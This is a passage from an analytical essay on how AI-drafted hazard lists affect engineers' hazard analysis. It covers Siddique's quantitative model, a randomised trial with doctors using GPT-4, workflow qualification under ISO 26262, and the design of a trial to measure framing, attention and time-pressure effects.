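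Using AI for clerical work looks better than Siddique's 0.84 if the engineer spends the time saved on analysis. Suppose that 40 of a project's 100 hours are clerical. If AI saves 30% of those, the time for analysis can rise by 12 hours, from 60 to 72. On the same curve, the engineer would then find about 90% of the hazards, or 88% after allowing for clerical mistakes. If the manager takes the 12 hours away, analysis time stays at 60 hours and the clerical mistakes remain.

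Engineers might also be able to reduce the effect without changing who goes first. Tetteh and colleagues' tool must pause after each major section and prompt the engineer to add, remove or expand anything. It must also warn that it may have missed hazards in a particular area and prompt the engineer for more. These prompts direct some attention back to finding omissions. But the tool chooses which area to mention, so the prompt could frame the search as the draft does.

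### A trial with doctors

The closest experimental comparison of AI-first and human-first work comes from medicine. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) randomised 70 US doctors to one of two ways of using a customised version of GPT-4 to diagnose difficult cases. One group could use the AI from the start. The other group wrote their own answers first, then pasted them into the AI with the case, and it summarised where its answers and theirs agreed and differed.

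Doctors scored 85% on average when the AI went first and 82% when it went second. The difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval from −1.7 to 7.6 points). Doctors using ordinary reference tools scored 75%. The AI-first group did significantly better than the AI-second group, by 8.9 points, on the final diagnosis and the next steps, which matter most to a patient.

This result is consistent with Siddique's model. The AI alone scored 87% (the abstract gives 90%), better than the doctors, and the model also favours AI-first work in that situation. If the scores are treated as shares of hazards, its formulas predict 0.88 with the AI first and 0.86 with the doctor first, the same order that Everett and colleagues observed. The trial didn't test the case in which the model predicts harm, where the AI is weaker than the expert. Diagnosis is also a different task, because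 the doctor is looking for a few likely explanations, whereas a hazard analysis looks for everything that could go wrong.

The trial supports the idea that an engineer's list could narrow the AI's search. The researchers had instructed the AI to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's answers, but the transcripts suggested that its analysis followed what the doctor had written. An engineer can avoid this by running the AI in a separate session that has no access to the engineer's list, then comparing its output with the list.

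### Qualifying the workflow instead of the tool

Siddique concludes that the industry should qualify workflows as well as tools. Under tool qualification, a plausible hazard list that omits three hazards doesn't count as a malfunction, even if it stops the reviewer from looking for them. An FMEA table from an engineer's own analysis can also look identical to an AI draft that an engineer merely edited, so an assessor can't tell from the table how much independent thought went into it.

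Siddique proposes that assessors ask which way of working produced each part of the analysis, whether the AI was good enough for that way of working, and how many of the hazards came from the AI and received only editorial review. Assessors could ask the first and third questions today. Answering the second requires the threshold, which nobody can calculate without measured values.

The contrast with existing standards is less sharp than Siddique suggests, because ISO 26262 already takes account of the process around the tool. But the standard's scheme does not account for the tool making the reviewer worse. A team can count its engineer as a safeguard against missed hazards and assume the engineer performs as well as they would unaided, even if they read the AI's list first.

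Siddique also says the model gives a minimum time for analysis, below which quality is worse than an unaided engineer's. With the paper's own values, there is no such minimum. Restoring the full 40 hours raises the AI-first result only from 0.68 to 0.70, and reaching 0.85 would take about 160 hours. A manager who believed these figures would have good reason to change the order of work rather than protect the schedule of an AI-first review.

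Tan offers a more practical way to qualify a workflow. Engineers divide it into small units and, for each one, record the requirement, what the AI may do, how its output is accepted, what happens if it is rejected, and the evidence that these arrangements work. The AI may not take part until the evidence is complete. Tan's categories separate an engineer who accepts an AI's draft from one who writes the analysis with the AI's advice, but they do not require the engineer to think first. For hazard analysis, the record would also need to show whether the engineer or the AI went first and how many hours the engineer had.

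For units with an automatic check, Tan works out when the change is an improvement. The AI's output goes ahead if it passes the check, and otherwise the work goes to a fallback that does as well as the existing process would have done. The gain in the share of correct results is then at least

*P* × (*m* − *e* − *s*)

*P* is the share of outputs that pass, and *m* is the error rate of the existing process on those same cases. Of the outputs that pass, *e* is the share that breaks the formal version of the requirement, and *s* is the share that meets the formal version but not the real requirement. If 80% pass, the existing process gets 5% of those cases wrong, the check is perfect (*e* = 0) and *s* is 2%, the gain is at least 2.4 percentage points. *m* has to be measured on the same cases because a check may pass only easy ones, which the existing process rarely gets wrong.

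Tan makes no such claim for cases where a person decides whether to accept the AI's draft. The proof requires rejected work to be redone as well as it would have been done without AI, which can't be assumed if the person redoing it has already read the draft. Siddique's model tries to describe this case, so its parameters are worth measuring.

Qualifying a workflow is also likely to cost more than a buyer expects. The CfAA, a research centre for safety-critical systems at the University of York, says organisations need to build a wider system around a generative AI tool to compensate for its failures. It compares the effort to building custom software rather than using off-the-shelf software, and warns that a use that worked in a prototype may not be viable.

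### A trial that would measure the parameters

Siddique calls for controlled studies in which safety engineers do hazard analyses in each of the four ways of working. The most useful version would add a fifth group with no AI and give every group the same number of engineers and hours. Everett and colleagues took their baseline from doctors' first answers, but those doctors knew the AI would come next and may have tried less hard than doctors working alone.

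Before the trial, a separate panel would use accident records and its own analysis to list the hazards of a design that has never been public. The organisers would then have a language model draft an analysis, and note which hazards on the panel's list it missed. Using these real omissions is better than deleting rows at random, because the hazards that language models miss may also be unusually hard for people to find. Everyone in the AI-first group would get the same draft. The main result would compare the share of the omitted hazards that this group finds with the share that the unaided group finds. Assessors who don't know which group wrote each analysis would score it and count any invalid hazards, which Siddique's model leaves out.

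The trial could measure each mechanism separately:

| Mechanism | Siddique's value | Possible measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | 0.8 | The range of hazard types that engineers consider, with and without the draft |
| Attention | 0.3 | Screen recordings that show how long engineers spend on the draft's entries and on looking for others |
| Self-doubt | 0.7 | The share of suspected hazards, spoken aloud as engineers think of them, that reach the final list |
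| Time pressure | 0.6 | Random assignment to five hours or three |

Recording when each unaided engineer finds each hazard would also replace the assumed curve for diminishing returns with a real one.

A fairly small trial could detect an effect near the break-even point. Suppose the draft omits ten hazards, unaided engineers find 85% of them, and reviewers find 67% as many, or 57%. If the results for hazards examined by the same engineer have a correlation of 0.2, about 11 engineers in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A larger trial would be needed to tell whether the true value is above or below the break-even point. Distinguishing the 78% from the clinical notes from the break-even 67% would require about 70 engineers in each group.

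A single session would still not show changes over time. Siddique treats the parameters as fixed but suspects that the effect is strong at first, weakens as engineers learn to compensate, and may return as they grow complacent. *The Geometry of Learning Under AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) models this kind of change by assuming that people delegate more when the AI does better than they do, and that their skill grows with use and decays without it. In the model, AI help can raise performance in the short run and lower it later, even though every decision to delegate aims to reduce errors. This result is also mathematical rather than observed.

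Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance dealt with such changes. They propose a design in which some people always have the tool, some never have it, and others start or stop using it at different times. Comparing new users with people who have never had the tool shows its immediate effect, and comparing long-term users with new ones shows the effect of getting used to it. If a hazard tool first raised the share of hazards found by five points, and the share then fell by eight as people got used to the tool, a short trial would show a gain even though the firm would eventually find a smaller share than before, by three points. Results from people who stop using the tool show whether their unaided skill has changed. Wang and Baiocchi assume the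 tool stays the same throughout, so the trial's organisers would have to prevent the provider from updating the language model.

The order of assisted and unassisted work also needs to be random. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a study in which 552 US adults practised checking health claims, most of them with an AI that always showed the correct answer. In the two AI groups, accuracy fell from about 90% on four assisted claims to between 64% and 69% on four unassisted ones. But the unassisted claims always came last, so tiredness could have contributed to the fall. When 474 participants returned about eight days later to judge new claims without the AI, the study detected no advantage for those who had seen the evidence before the AI's answer. For hazard analysis, the organisers could give each engineer several designs and randomly choose which come with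 a draft.
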